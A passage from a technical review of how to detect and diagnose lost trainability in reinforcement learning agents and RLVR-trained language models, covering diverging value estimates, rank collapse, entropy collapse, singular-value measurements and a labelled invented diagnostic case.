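Hussing and colleagues prevented the divergence by scaling the critic's final features to length 1. Since Q is the product of those features and the output weights w, |Q| cannot exceed ‖w‖, and only the output layer can increase the scale of the predictions. With this change, the agent started learning immediately after its 100,000 initial updates. In ordinary training with 8 or 32 updates per environment step, normalized agents clearly outperformed unnormalized agents trained without weight resets.

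### Following both signals in the same runs

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares rank loss with diverging value estimates across 612 training runs of SAC and TD3, a related algorithm without an entropy bonus. At least 67 of these runs repeat or continue others. The agents learned five simulated locomotion tasks with 2 to 16 updates per environment step. Their critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalization, a deliberate stress test that made divergence common enough to study. A guard stopped any run whose critic loss exceeded 100 million or whose average absolute Q-value, |Q|, exceeded 1 million.

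On HalfCheetah, a running robot, more than three quarters of the critic's units became dormant, but the guard stopped none of the runs. With 16 updates per step, the median return was about 25 at 20,000 to 30,000 steps and rose to 426 by 60,000. The value estimates stayed in the hundreds, which is plausible given the rewards. One agent that continued to 200,000 steps earned about 2.3 per step, which corresponds to a discounted value of about 230, and its |Q| never exceeded 266.

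Dormancy may still have reduced performance, since agents with periodically reset critics earned more reward at 60,000 steps in all six paired comparisons. The continued learning also shows only that the critics could keep up with one gradually changing task, because the researchers never gave them an unrelated target to fit.

Runs with identical settings but different seeds had different outcomes on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and Ant, a four-legged one. With four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs within 80,000 steps. At that point, the typical |Q| on Walker2d was about 200,000. A true value that large would require a reward of 2,000 at every step, but the median run's best return was 449.

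Bu and colleagues asked whether measurements up to step 15,000 could identify the runs that would diverge. They scored each measurement by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the measurement gives a randomly chosen diverging run a higher risk than a randomly chosen surviving run. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. To avoid testing a rule on the data used to fit it, they scored each run with a rule fitted to all the others.

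| Measurement at step 15,000 | AUC on Walker2d | AUC on Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of \|Q\| since step 5,000 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Size of \|Q\| | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Fall in feature rank after learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The fitting pushes dormancy's scores below chance. Leaving out a diverging run makes divergence slightly rarer among the remaining runs, so an uninformative rule assigns that run a slightly lower risk. Without fitting, dormancy scored 0.53 and 0.43, both close to chance.

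Divergence could be predicted from value growth long before the guard stopped the runs. After step 15,000, |Q| in the diverging runs still had to grow by a median factor of 122 on Walker2d and 389 on Ant to trigger the guard. The Walker2d forecast is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers chose the measurement period using the first 32 runs, where the unfitted AUC was 0.88. In three later sets of runs, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.75.

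The feature-rank result complicates the paper's title. Rank fell sharply when learning began in most critics, including those on HalfCheetah, and this drop was harmless. The later fall predicted divergence about as well as value growth did. In 24 diverging runs that the researchers logged more often, |Q| departed from its recent level in all 24 and rank did so in 14. Where both changed, rank changed a median of 500 steps later, but measurements were also 500 steps apart, so the order is uncertain. Either change could cause the other, or both could have a common cause.

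Adding layer normalization did not separate rank loss from diverging value estimates. On Walker2d, the guard stopped 17 of 32 ordinary runs and none of the 32 normalized runs with the same seeds. But normalization slowed value growth, kept rank high and nearly eliminated dormant units at the same time. It also cut the return to about a third in pairs where neither run diverged. A more informative experiment would cap the size of the values while leaving rank free to fall, for example by using unit-length features and fixing the norm of the output weights.

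Growth in |Q| can also reverse. The guard ended every run it flagged, so the researchers couldn't see whether |Q| would have come back down in those runs. When they continued four surviving Ant runs to 200,000 steps, |Q| fell more than tenfold from its peak in all four, in one case from about 70,000 to 264.

These forecasts may not apply to ordinary agents. All ten large-network runs diverged within 30,000 steps, but none of 24 Walker2d runs with 256-unit hidden layers and smaller batches diverged in 40,000 steps at 16 updates per step. No Ant run in the forecasting test logged a positive return. For TD3, the growth rate had an AUC of 0.63, indistinguishable from chance. The warning threshold did not transfer even between the SAC tasks, as the threshold chosen for Ant would have stopped 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs.

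### False and missed alarms from rank alone

The most common false alarm comes from comparing feature rank with its value before training. In 204 of 234 runs in the main comparison of tasks and update ratios, the untrained critic had the highest rank of the run. On HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step, the median rank fell from 415 to 120 at the first measurement after learning began. An alarm set to go off when rank fell below 60% of its peak would have gone off immediately. When Bu and colleagues instead measured the peak after that first drop, the alarm never went off, because rank stayed at 73% or more of the new peak.

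A later baseline doesn't remove every false alarm. After 30,000 steps on Ant with four updates per step, rank had typically fallen 90% from its later peak, but two thirds of the runs that continued to 80,000 steps did not diverge. Those agents earned no useful reward, so the low rank may have reflected a real problem, but it did not mean the critic was about to diverge.

Missed alarms are harder to notice because the log looks normal. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the median fall in rank after learning began was only 1%, yet one of ten runs with 16 updates per step diverged. In the more detailed logs, 10 of the 24 diverging runs showed no clear change in rank during their last 10,000 steps. Rank may already have fallen, but someone watching for a new drop would have had no warning, while |Q| was visibly climbing in every run. SAC already computes |Q| at every critic update, so logging it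 takes almost no extra work, whereas measuring feature rank requires a separate batch of states and a singular value decomposition.

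## Reading the indicators in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Pretraining gives a language model most of its abilities, so the model can usually do part of its task before reinforcement learning starts. Once training begins, its policy entropy often falls sharply within a few hundred updates, while its weight matrices barely change. Entropy therefore indicates reduced trainability far more often than weight rank does, and many of these indications are false.

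### Verifiable rewards and token entropy

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer to a math problem or runs its code against tests. It typically gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, which needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response i the advantage

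Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Training then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely, with clipping as in PPO.

Token entropy is the policy entropy of the model's choice of next token, calculated over the whole vocabulary at each position in a response. Logs usually show the average over all tokens in a batch of responses. This average is low even when the model has many ways to answer, because most tokens complete a word or formula that earlier tokens have already determined. Suppose 10% of tokens have an entropy of 1.5 nats and the rest have 0.02. The average is 0.168. If the entropy of the uncertain tokens falls to 0.5 nats, the average falls to 0.068. For those tokens, the drop is equivalent to going from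 4.5 equally likely options to 1.6.

### A curve that predicts reward from entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families on math and programming problems. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without an entropy bonus or similar intervention, entropy collapsed in every run. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

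They found that a simple curve linked validation accuracy R to entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 0.205 at 0.5 nats, 0.368 at 0.1 nats and 0.4 at zero, so a model with 0.1 nats left could gain at most another 0.032.

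In these runs, the curve fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms produced the same curve, and the coefficients a and b varied smoothly with model size.

The curve's good fit does not establish Cui and colleagues' interpretation that the model trades entropy for reward until no entropy is left. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so many smooth functions would relate one to the other. A model that had learned most of what its training data could teach would produce a similar curve, and its low entropy would be a result of that learning. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relationship may not be universal, since studies with other models or with off-policy data found different patterns.

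Their two interventions, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, are more informative. Both target tokens whose log-probability and advantage have a high covariance, which lowers entropy in a softmax policy. Clip-Cov blocks the gradients of a few such tokens, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. In *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library verl, they report that when entropy plateaued under ordinary GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. Average accuracy across seven math benchmarks was also higher than with GRPO, by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.

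This is reasonable evidence that ordinary GRPO stops too early, and it means the ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model and data. The page describes improvements on all benchmarks, but in its results table Clip-Cov scores slightly below GRPO on AMC, a set of competition problems, at both model sizes.

### Improving without losing entropy

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* shows that a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model with an entropy bonus that grew whenever entropy was below its starting level and shrank whenever it was above. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult math exam, kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run, which had improved quickly and then stalled.

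They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance during training:

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| MATH500 (math) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (math) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

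The model trained only on math. As entropy fell, accuracy tended to rise on programming, as Cui and colleagues' curve predicts, but tended to fall on instruction following. These correlations don't separate the effect of entropy from that of anything else that changes over a run, but they show that the same drop in entropy can accompany progress on one task and decline on another.

The paper attributes most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. The model usually samples tokens that it already considers likely, so reinforcing them concentrates the distribution further. Reducing the weight of these tokens in the loss let the researchers control entropy.

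Clipping also affects entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that clipping updates with positive advantages lowers entropy, while clipping those with negative advantages raises it. A rare token that leads to a correct answer soon reaches the upper limit, which stops its probability from rising further. A lower limit can likewise stop a rare token from becoming rarer. In *Revisiting Entropy*, raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% prevented the collapse. Clipping settings can therefore lower entropy even when rewards carry no information, as in Chen and colleagues' coin-flip experiments.

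Low entropy is not always a problem. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its final models solved 61% and 71% of MATH500 problems. The best 7-billion-parameter model solved 77%. The methods ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes low-entropy runs that usefully refined what the model already did well, and other runs that kept their entropy while accuracy fluctuated. It recommends reading entropy alongside validation results.

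### When entropy rises

In some failed runs, entropy rises instead of falling. YSS and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter models in four combinations of model and dataset. Reward collapsed in all four after roughly 160 to 600 gradient steps, and entropy rose sharply at the same time, so monitoring only for low entropy would have missed every failure.

Their explanation uses the same covariance rule as entropy collapse, but with the sign reversed, so small increases accumulate over many updates. The two entropy filters' effects on reward matched their effects on entropy. Discarding only the updates predicted to raise entropy most kept reward stable. Also discarding those predicted to lower it most made reward collapse sooner, in one combination after 250 steps instead of about 500. The second filter removed more of the training signal, so the first did not work merely by making the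 model learn less.

This is good evidence that controlling the rise in entropy prevents the failure, but it doesn't explain why entropy starts to rise in some runs. YSS and colleagues chose configurations they knew would collapse, so the results also don't show how common such failures are.

Entropy can also rise and fall repeatedly. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language-model agents to complete simulated household tasks and shop on a simulated website. Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required format for actions, then rose sharply, subsided and rose again. During the rises, reward often stalled or fell, and the agents repeated more sentences and chose more product attributes that did not appear on the web page.

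Li and colleagues' explanation is that correct and incorrect attempts at these tasks look very similar to the network, so their gradients interfere. Let g₁ be the gradient of the log-probability of a correct attempt and g₂ that of an incorrect one, with advantages of 1 and −1. A small training step changes the correct attempt's log-probability in proportion to

‖g₁‖² − g₁ · g₂.

Suppose g₁ has length 1 and g₂ has length 2. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, the result is 0.8, and the correct attempt becomes more likely. If the cosine is 0.9, the result is −0.8, and the correct attempt becomes less likely even though it earned the reward.

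By this stage, correctly formatted attempts are among the agent's most likely ones. Suppressing them spreads probability over other outputs, which raises entropy. The agent's attempts then vary more and interfere less with each other, so the correct ones become likely again. As the policy settles on them, its attempts become similar again and the cycle restarts.

Incorrect attempts did interfere more strongly before one such rise than after it. Adding a loss that separates the representations of correct and incorrect attempts improved a Qwen model's results by about three percentage points on each task. It also raised a Llama model's success rate, which had collapsed to zero, to about 80%. These results support the explanation, although the added loss might stabilize training in other ways too.

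Li and colleagues present the cycles as unique to agents that act over many steps. YSS and colleagues saw entropy rise in the same way on ordinary math problems, but their plots stop where reward collapses, so it is unclear whether entropy would have come back down.

### Fine-tuning that leaves too little to learn from

Before RLVR, developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested whether too much SFT makes later reinforcement learning less effective. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 programming problems, saved five checkpoints, and trained each with GRPO for 400 steps. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does. Each value is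 an average over three seeds.

| Passes over the SFT data | Entropy before RLVR (nats) | Pass@1 before RLVR | Best pass@10 during RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 did worst in RLVR, although selecting checkpoints by pass@1 is common. Its entropy also fell fastest during RLVR. Aphale and Liu measured entropy at the first token of the response on five problems and recorded the lowest of the five values. Between steps 10 and 400, this minimum fell from 0.018 to 0.004 nats for the most fine-tuned checkpoint and from 0.078 to 0.049 nats for the least fine-tuned. These values are for a single token position, so they are not comparable with an average over whole responses.

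Their proposed mechanism follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. When each of g responses succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is

pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ.

A group of eight is more likely than not to have identical rewards once p falls below 0.083. By step 200, pass@1 for the most fine-tuned checkpoint had fallen to 0.020. At that value, the formula gives an 85% chance that a group provides no gradient.

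This explains why the model struggled to recover, but not why it got worse. At its initial pass@1 of 0.187, a group had only a 19% chance of receiving identical rewards, and such a group produces no gradient, so it does not push the policy in a worse direction. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum and weight decay eroded the model's ability, but they did not test this.

The formula also needs the success rate on each problem, and an average hides differences between problems. If the model never solved half of the problems and solved the other half 37.4% of the time, the average would still be 0.187, but about 51% of groups would have identical rewards. Logging the actual share of such groups is therefore better, and it takes almost no computation because the rewards are already available.

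The size of the effect is uncertain too. The best pass@10 during training differed by 0.325 between the first and last checkpoints in the table. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 samples per problem to evaluate the models after RLVR, pass@10 was 0.597 and 0.553, a difference of 0.044. By this measure, RLVR lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints, though it fell most for the most fine-tuned one.

More fine-tuning lowered the entropy of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but its best pass@10 stayed between 0.86 and 0.89. Its initial pass@1 was at least 0.351, so most groups should have contained both successes and failures. The most fine-tuned DeepSeek checkpoint did well despite having lower entropy than the least fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint, so an entropy threshold set on one model may not work for another.

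Aphale and Liu tried raising entropy directly with label smoothing, which trains the model to spread some probability over the whole vocabulary, including useless tokens. It did not help. Pass@1 before RLVR rose to 0.600, but the best pass@10 during RLVR was only 0.214. Ten attempts cannot do worse than one on the same problems, so either RLVR damaged this model early or the two evaluations were not comparable. Identical rewards within a group are unlikely to have been the initial cause, since a success rate of 0.6 would produce them in only about 2% of groups.

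*Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a failure that fits the identical-reward mechanism better. The MATH500 accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses reached the length limit and almost never contained a final answer in the required format. Around that time, most updates had no reward differences to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely had any tokens to act on.

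Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's choices. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens needed to make up 95% of the probability at each step. The count was higher in three models fine-tuned on reasoning examples from outside sources than in their base model, but not in a model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu's model went over the same 5,000 problems up to six times, so repetition may have contributed more to its narrowing than fine-tuning itself.

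Aphale and Liu suggest that entropy collapse is a symptom of lost plasticity. They gave several checkpoints the same further training, which resembles a direct test of trainability, but each checkpoint learned from its own responses. Even a fully trainable network learns nothing if all its responses fail. Training each checkpoint on the same correct solutions to new problems would distinguish lost plasticity from a lack of successful responses to learn from.

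### Singular values barely change

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared the weights of language models before and after RLVR. Their measure of change in the singular values is

‖σ(W₁) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖,

where σ(W) lists the singular values of a matrix from largest to smallest, and W₀ and W₁ are the weights before and after training. The singular values were nearly identical after RLVR, including in agents that search the web or write software. SFT changed them much more.

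They also found that RLVR left between 36% and 92% of individual weights exactly unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. Much of this was due to rounding, because the models stored their weights in a 16-bit format that cannot represent very small changes. Most of the effect disappeared with a higher learning rate. A large share of unchanged weights is therefore not a sign that gradients have vanished.

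*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that singular values changed by about 0.01% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 RLVR updates. The change in singular values was about 2% to 3% of the total change in the weights for RLVR and 32% for SFT. Together, the RLVR figures imply that the weights moved by only about 0.3% to 0.5% of their norm.

A small random change would give nearly the same low share as RLVR, so the low share does not by itself show that training protects the singular values. If the change is written in terms of the matrix's own singular directions, only its diagonal affects the singular values to first order. In a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, the diagonal contains 2,000 of 4 million entries, so it accounts for about 1/√2,000, or 2.2%, of the length of a random change. *ISO* makes a similar comparison using squared lengths and reports that the change along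 these directions was 1.02 to 1.35 times the amount expected at random for RLVR, and 89 to 1,364 times for SFT.

This weakens one argument in *The Path Not Taken*, that a pretrained model's structure steers RLVR away from changing the model's singular values. The paper has better evidence that this structure affects which individual weights change. Rotating some layers before training removed the usual pattern of updates in those layers but not in the others.

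Small changes in singular values could still matter, so *ISO* tested whether RLVR's gains depended on them. Restoring the original singular values after RLVR, while keeping the new singular directions, preserved most of the gains. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with its singular values fixed took 260 updates to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 400, and it finished 2.2 points ahead. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training only the singular values gave little improvement.

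Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, reached a similar conclusion across 12 post-training sequences in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the old and new lists of singular values was above 0.9999 at every stage. They also removed the diagonal part of each weight change and tested the models on five math benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly helped, the average score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's.

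The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained by SFT to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its score fell by 20.3 points. *ISO* compares this same SFT stage with RLVR, so the contrast between 2% and 32% involves an extreme case. In the wider set, Qi and colleagues found that the diagonal part did not cleanly separate SFT from reinforcement learning. Their cosine measure is also fairly insensitive, since it can still be 0.9999 when the singular values shift by 1.4%, over a hundred times the shift in *ISO*.

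The weight norm isn't very informative either, because it can't change by a larger fraction than the singular values do, and in *ISO* they change by about 0.01%. The condition number may be an exception because it depends on the smallest singular value. In a matrix with a norm of 100, a shift of 0.01% of the norm is 0.01, which is enough to reduce a singular value of 0.001 to zero.

### Low-rank changes, weights and adapters

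Developers often train language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses

W = W₀ + BA.

If B has r columns, the change BA has rank at most r. For example, if W₀ is a full-rank 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, adding a change of rank 8 leaves W with rank at least 4,088.

An adapter's low rank is a design choice and is not evidence of lost trainability. *The Path Not Taken* cites a report that rank-1 adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning. Someone who logged only the rank of the adapter's update, BA, might think such a model had collapsed when its weights were fine. A comparison of weight rank before and after training should use the combined matrix W. Without an adapter, nothing caps the rank of the weight change, and that rank describes what training did rather than what the model can still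 learn.

An adapter's rank limit also doesn't determine how well it works. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts from the strongest singular directions of the original weights. *The Path Not Taken* compared PiSSA with ordinary LoRA at the same ranks and found that PiSSA had no clear advantage and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. Aphale and Liu used a rank of 128 for every checkpoint, so a change in the rank limit cannot explain their results.

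### What falling entropy and flat weight rank mean together

Entropy can fall a long way without any change in the singular values of the weights. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the difference between their logits is w · h, where h is the final layer's input and w is the difference between the tokens' output weights. If the product of the lengths of w and h is 200 and the angle between them is 89.43 degrees, the logit difference is 2 and the entropy is 0.365 nats. Turning w 0.86 degrees toward h raises the logit difference to 5 and lowers the entropy to 0.040 nats. The length of w, which is its only singular value, stays the same.

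If entropy falls while weight rank stays flat, rank loss is unlikely to be the cause. More likely, training may be reinforcing answers the model already favors, clipping may be limiting how much the probability of rare tokens can increase, or the model may have little left to learn from the training problems. If validation accuracy is still rising, the fall in entropy may be harmless. If accuracy has stalled and most groups have identical rewards, the model is getting little useful feedback.

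An unchanged weight rank does not show that the network is still trainable. RLVR changes behavior mainly by changing singular directions, which weight rank does not measure, and feature rank can fall while weight rank stays the same. Most of the spectral measurements also come from released models whose training succeeded, so they show that an unchanged spectrum is normal in such runs, but not whether the spectrum also stays the same when training fails. A large change in weight rank during RLVR would still be unusual enough to investigate.

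### Plasticity loss in small language models

The clearest evidence that language models can lose plasticity comes from training on next-word prediction, not reinforcement learning. In experiments by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, models with 5 million to 314 million parameters eventually became worse at learning an unfamiliar language.

Those models were much smaller than the ones in most RLVR experiments and went through far more training on changing data, in some cases more than a dozen cycles of languages. RLVR moved the weights in *ISO*'s 1.5-billion-parameter model by less than 1% of their norm, so the same kind of damage may not have had time to develop.

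Results could differ for longer sequences of RLVR tasks. *ISO* includes a two-stage sequence in which a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model learned spatial reasoning and then robot manipulation. Changes in singular values accounted for only about 2% of the total weight change over both stages. The researchers did not compare how well the model learned the second task with how well it would have learned it without the first, as a test for loss of plasticity requires.

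## From readings to a diagnosis and a remedy

When an agent stalls, several readings have usually changed together, so the log alone rarely identifies the cause. The most reliable way to find it is to change one thing at a time and see whether learning resumes. Each test requires more training, so it makes sense to use the log first to rule out as many causes as possible.

### What to log and how often

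| Reading | How often | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on the states the agent visits | Every batch | Entropy on the probe states |
| Entropy on a few hundred fixed probe states | Every checkpoint | Its value early in training |
| σ in each action dimension | Every batch | Its starting value |
| Average and largest value estimates | Every batch | The largest possible return |
| Gradient norm, and update size relative to the weights | Every batch | Their recent averages |
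| Norm of each layer | Every checkpoint | Its value at initialization |
| Singular values of each layer | Every 10,000 updates or so | Their values at initialization |

The gradient norm should be logged before clipping. Yuan and colleagues clip it to 0.5 in their PPO experiments, so a log made after clipping would show 0.5 whether the true norm was 0.6 or 60. For a language model trained with GRPO, the log should also include the share of groups whose responses all earn the same reward.

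Only the singular values take long to compute. *SingularClip* reports 51 milliseconds per 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, so a SAC agent with three such matrices would need about 0.15 seconds per measurement. Over a million updates, measuring every 10,000 updates would add 15 seconds, while measuring after every update would add about 43 hours.

Yuan and colleagues' Plasticine library automates part of this. It builds on CleanRL's training scripts and supports PPO and C51, a variant of DQN that predicts the full distribution of returns. Its six measurements are the shares of dormant and active units, two versions of feature rank, the change in the weights between two checkpoints, and the gradient norm. They don't include policy entropy, σ, value estimates or the singular values of the weights.

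The library also has more than a dozen remedies, including layer resets, normalize-and-project and Parseval regularization, which can serve as ready-made tests. It offers changing tasks too, with ProcGen games that switch to a new level every 2 million steps and simulated robots that get a new task every million steps.

### What the log can rule out

A sensible order of checks is:

1. Compare the agent's return, with exploration noise turned off, with the best known score for the task. If they are close, the agent may have little left to learn.
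2. Compare the value estimates with the largest possible return. Estimates above that limit mean that the critic is wrong, and rapid growth below it can be an early warning.
3. Look for differences in reward in the recent data. If every attempt earns the same reward, even a perfectly trainable network has nothing to learn from.
4. Check σ in each action dimension, or entropy on the probe states.
5. Check the size of the updates relative to the weights, and then the singular values.

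The order matters because some problems distort the readings further down the list. Grieco and colleagues showed through σ resets that a shrinking σ raises both the gradient norm and sharpness, so an apparent problem with the weights may be a narrow policy.

How quickly performance falls also helps identify the cause. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that unstable value learning was catastrophic, while plasticity loss and overfitting to early data tended to cause gradual declines. After a sudden collapse, the problem is therefore most likely in the value estimates. But none of the weight readings is conclusive. Wang and colleagues cite counterexamples in which update size, dormant units, feature rank and weight norm were all misleading.

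### Branching from one checkpoint

If several causes remain possible after checking the log, one can copy the agent from a single checkpoint, change one thing in each copy and train all the copies for the same number of steps. An additional copy should be left unchanged as a control. The checkpoint must include the optimizer's running averages, σ, the replay buffer and any statistics that normalize the observations. Otherwise the copies will differ from the original agent in unintended ways. Each copy also needs to be run with several random seeds, because a stalled agent sometimes recovers by chance.

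| The one change | If learning recovers | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reset σ or raise policy entropy | The policy was probably too narrow | More random behavior is not enough |
| Restore each normalized layer's initial norm | Updates had probably become too small relative to the weights | Norm growth is probably not the main problem |
| Clip the singular values, then restore the layer's norm | Uneven singular values were probably slowing learning | Low weight rank is probably harmless here |
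| Clear the optimizer's running averages | Old gradients were probably distorting the updates | The optimizer's memory is probably not to blame |
| Start fresh networks, but keep σ and the data | Something in the trained weights was the problem | Exploration, the data or the task is more likely |

Some of these changes also affect other readings. If a softmax policy with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an output layer without biases, dividing that layer's weights by three raises the policy's entropy from 0.168 to 1.10 nats. A test of the weight norm then also tests the effect of more exploration, so it is better to leave the output layer unchanged when restoring norms.

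Restoring norms can also temporarily enlarge Adam's steps. When a normalized layer's norm falls to a third, its gradient triples. Adam's average of squared gradients adjusts slowly, so with steady gradients, the steps grow to about 2.6 times their usual size. Multiplying the stored average gradient by three and the average squared gradient by nine prevents this.

Clearing Adam's averages also causes a jump in step size. If gradients are mostly noise, the usual settings typically change each weight by about 0.23 times the learning rate per step. The first step after a complete reset equals the learning rate. If someone clears the averages but not the step counter, the first step is 3.2 times the learning rate, about 14 times the typical size. A brief drop in return after clearing the averages is therefore not evidence against doing so.

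*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used resets in a similar way to the fresh-network test, to check whether plasticity loss was still limiting an agent. Dense networks relied on resets to recover, while large sparse ones kept learning without them. With PPO, though, fresh networks also behave differently and so collect different data. Nikishin and colleagues' plasticity injection avoids this at first because it leaves the agent's current predictions unchanged. Creating a fresh version of a language model would mean repeating its pretraining, which is impractical, so an earlier checkpoint has to be used instead.

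If only the fresh networks recover, two or more faults in the old weights may be acting together, and the next step is to test changes in combination. If even a new agent fails, the trained weights are unlikely to be the cause.

### An invented diagnosis

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A PPO agent controls the eight joints of a four-legged robot. Its networks use layer normalization, and its policy has one σ per joint. After 10 million steps it walks well, with a return of 4,000 per 1,000-step episode. Then the ground becomes less slippery. The return falls to 1,900 and is still there 4 million steps later.

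| Reading | At initialization | Before the change | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with mean actions | 0 | 4,000 | 1,900 |
| Entropy on visited and probe states (nats) | 11.35 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| σ in six of the joints | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| σ in the other two joints | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average value estimate | 0 | 400 | 190 |
| Gradient norm before clipping | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Norm of the second hidden layer, relative to initialization | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
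| Update size relative to that layer's weights | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Stable rank of that layer | 64 | 7 | 4 |
| Condition number of that layer | 1,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

The value estimates are plausible, since a return of 1,900 is 1.9 per step, which corresponds to a discounted value of 190 when γ is 0.99. Because σ does not depend on the state, entropy is the same on visited and probe states, so the fall in entropy is not due to the agent visiting different states.

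The second hidden layer looks worst, with a condition number 60 times its starting value and a stable rank 94% lower. However, its stable rank had already fallen to 7 while the agent was still walking well. Two joints now have almost no variation, although the average σ is an unremarkable 0.46. The agent's developers train five seeds of each branch for 3 million steps to find out which of these changes matters.

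| Branch | Average return at the end |
|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 1,900 (range 1,700 to 2,100) |
| Raise σ to 0.6 in the two narrow joints | 3,700 |
| Restore the hidden layers' initial norms | 2,050 |
| Clip the singular values, then restore the norm | 1,950 |
| Reset Adam | 1,850 |
| Fresh networks with the old σ values | 1,600 |
| Fresh networks with σ = 1 in every joint | 3,500 |

Raising σ in two joints was enough for the agent to relearn. The second hidden layer's stable rank stayed near 4 throughout that branch, so its low rank did not prevent recovery, though it may have slowed it. Restoring the norms, clipping the singular values and resetting Adam all gave average returns within the control's range.

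Of the two fresh-network branches, only the one that also reset σ recovered. A script that resets the whole agent normally resets σ as well, so without the branch that kept the old σ values, one could easily have blamed the weights.

The seven branches took 105 million steps, compared with 14 million for the original run. Running the control and the σ branch first would have taken 30 million steps and probably identified the cause. It therefore makes sense to start by testing the cause that the early checks suggest, even if another reading looks more dramatic.

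### Rolling back when entropy falls and reward is flat

Some remedies respond automatically to a reading. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Their rule uses moving averages of entropy, H̄, and of the score for final answers, ā. It detects a collapse at update u if

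H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

at several consecutive checks, where w is the length of the comparison window and the two δs are tolerances. A fall in entropy while the score is still rising does not trigger the rule. The score leaves out the bonuses and penalties in the training reward, because changes in those could hide a plateau.

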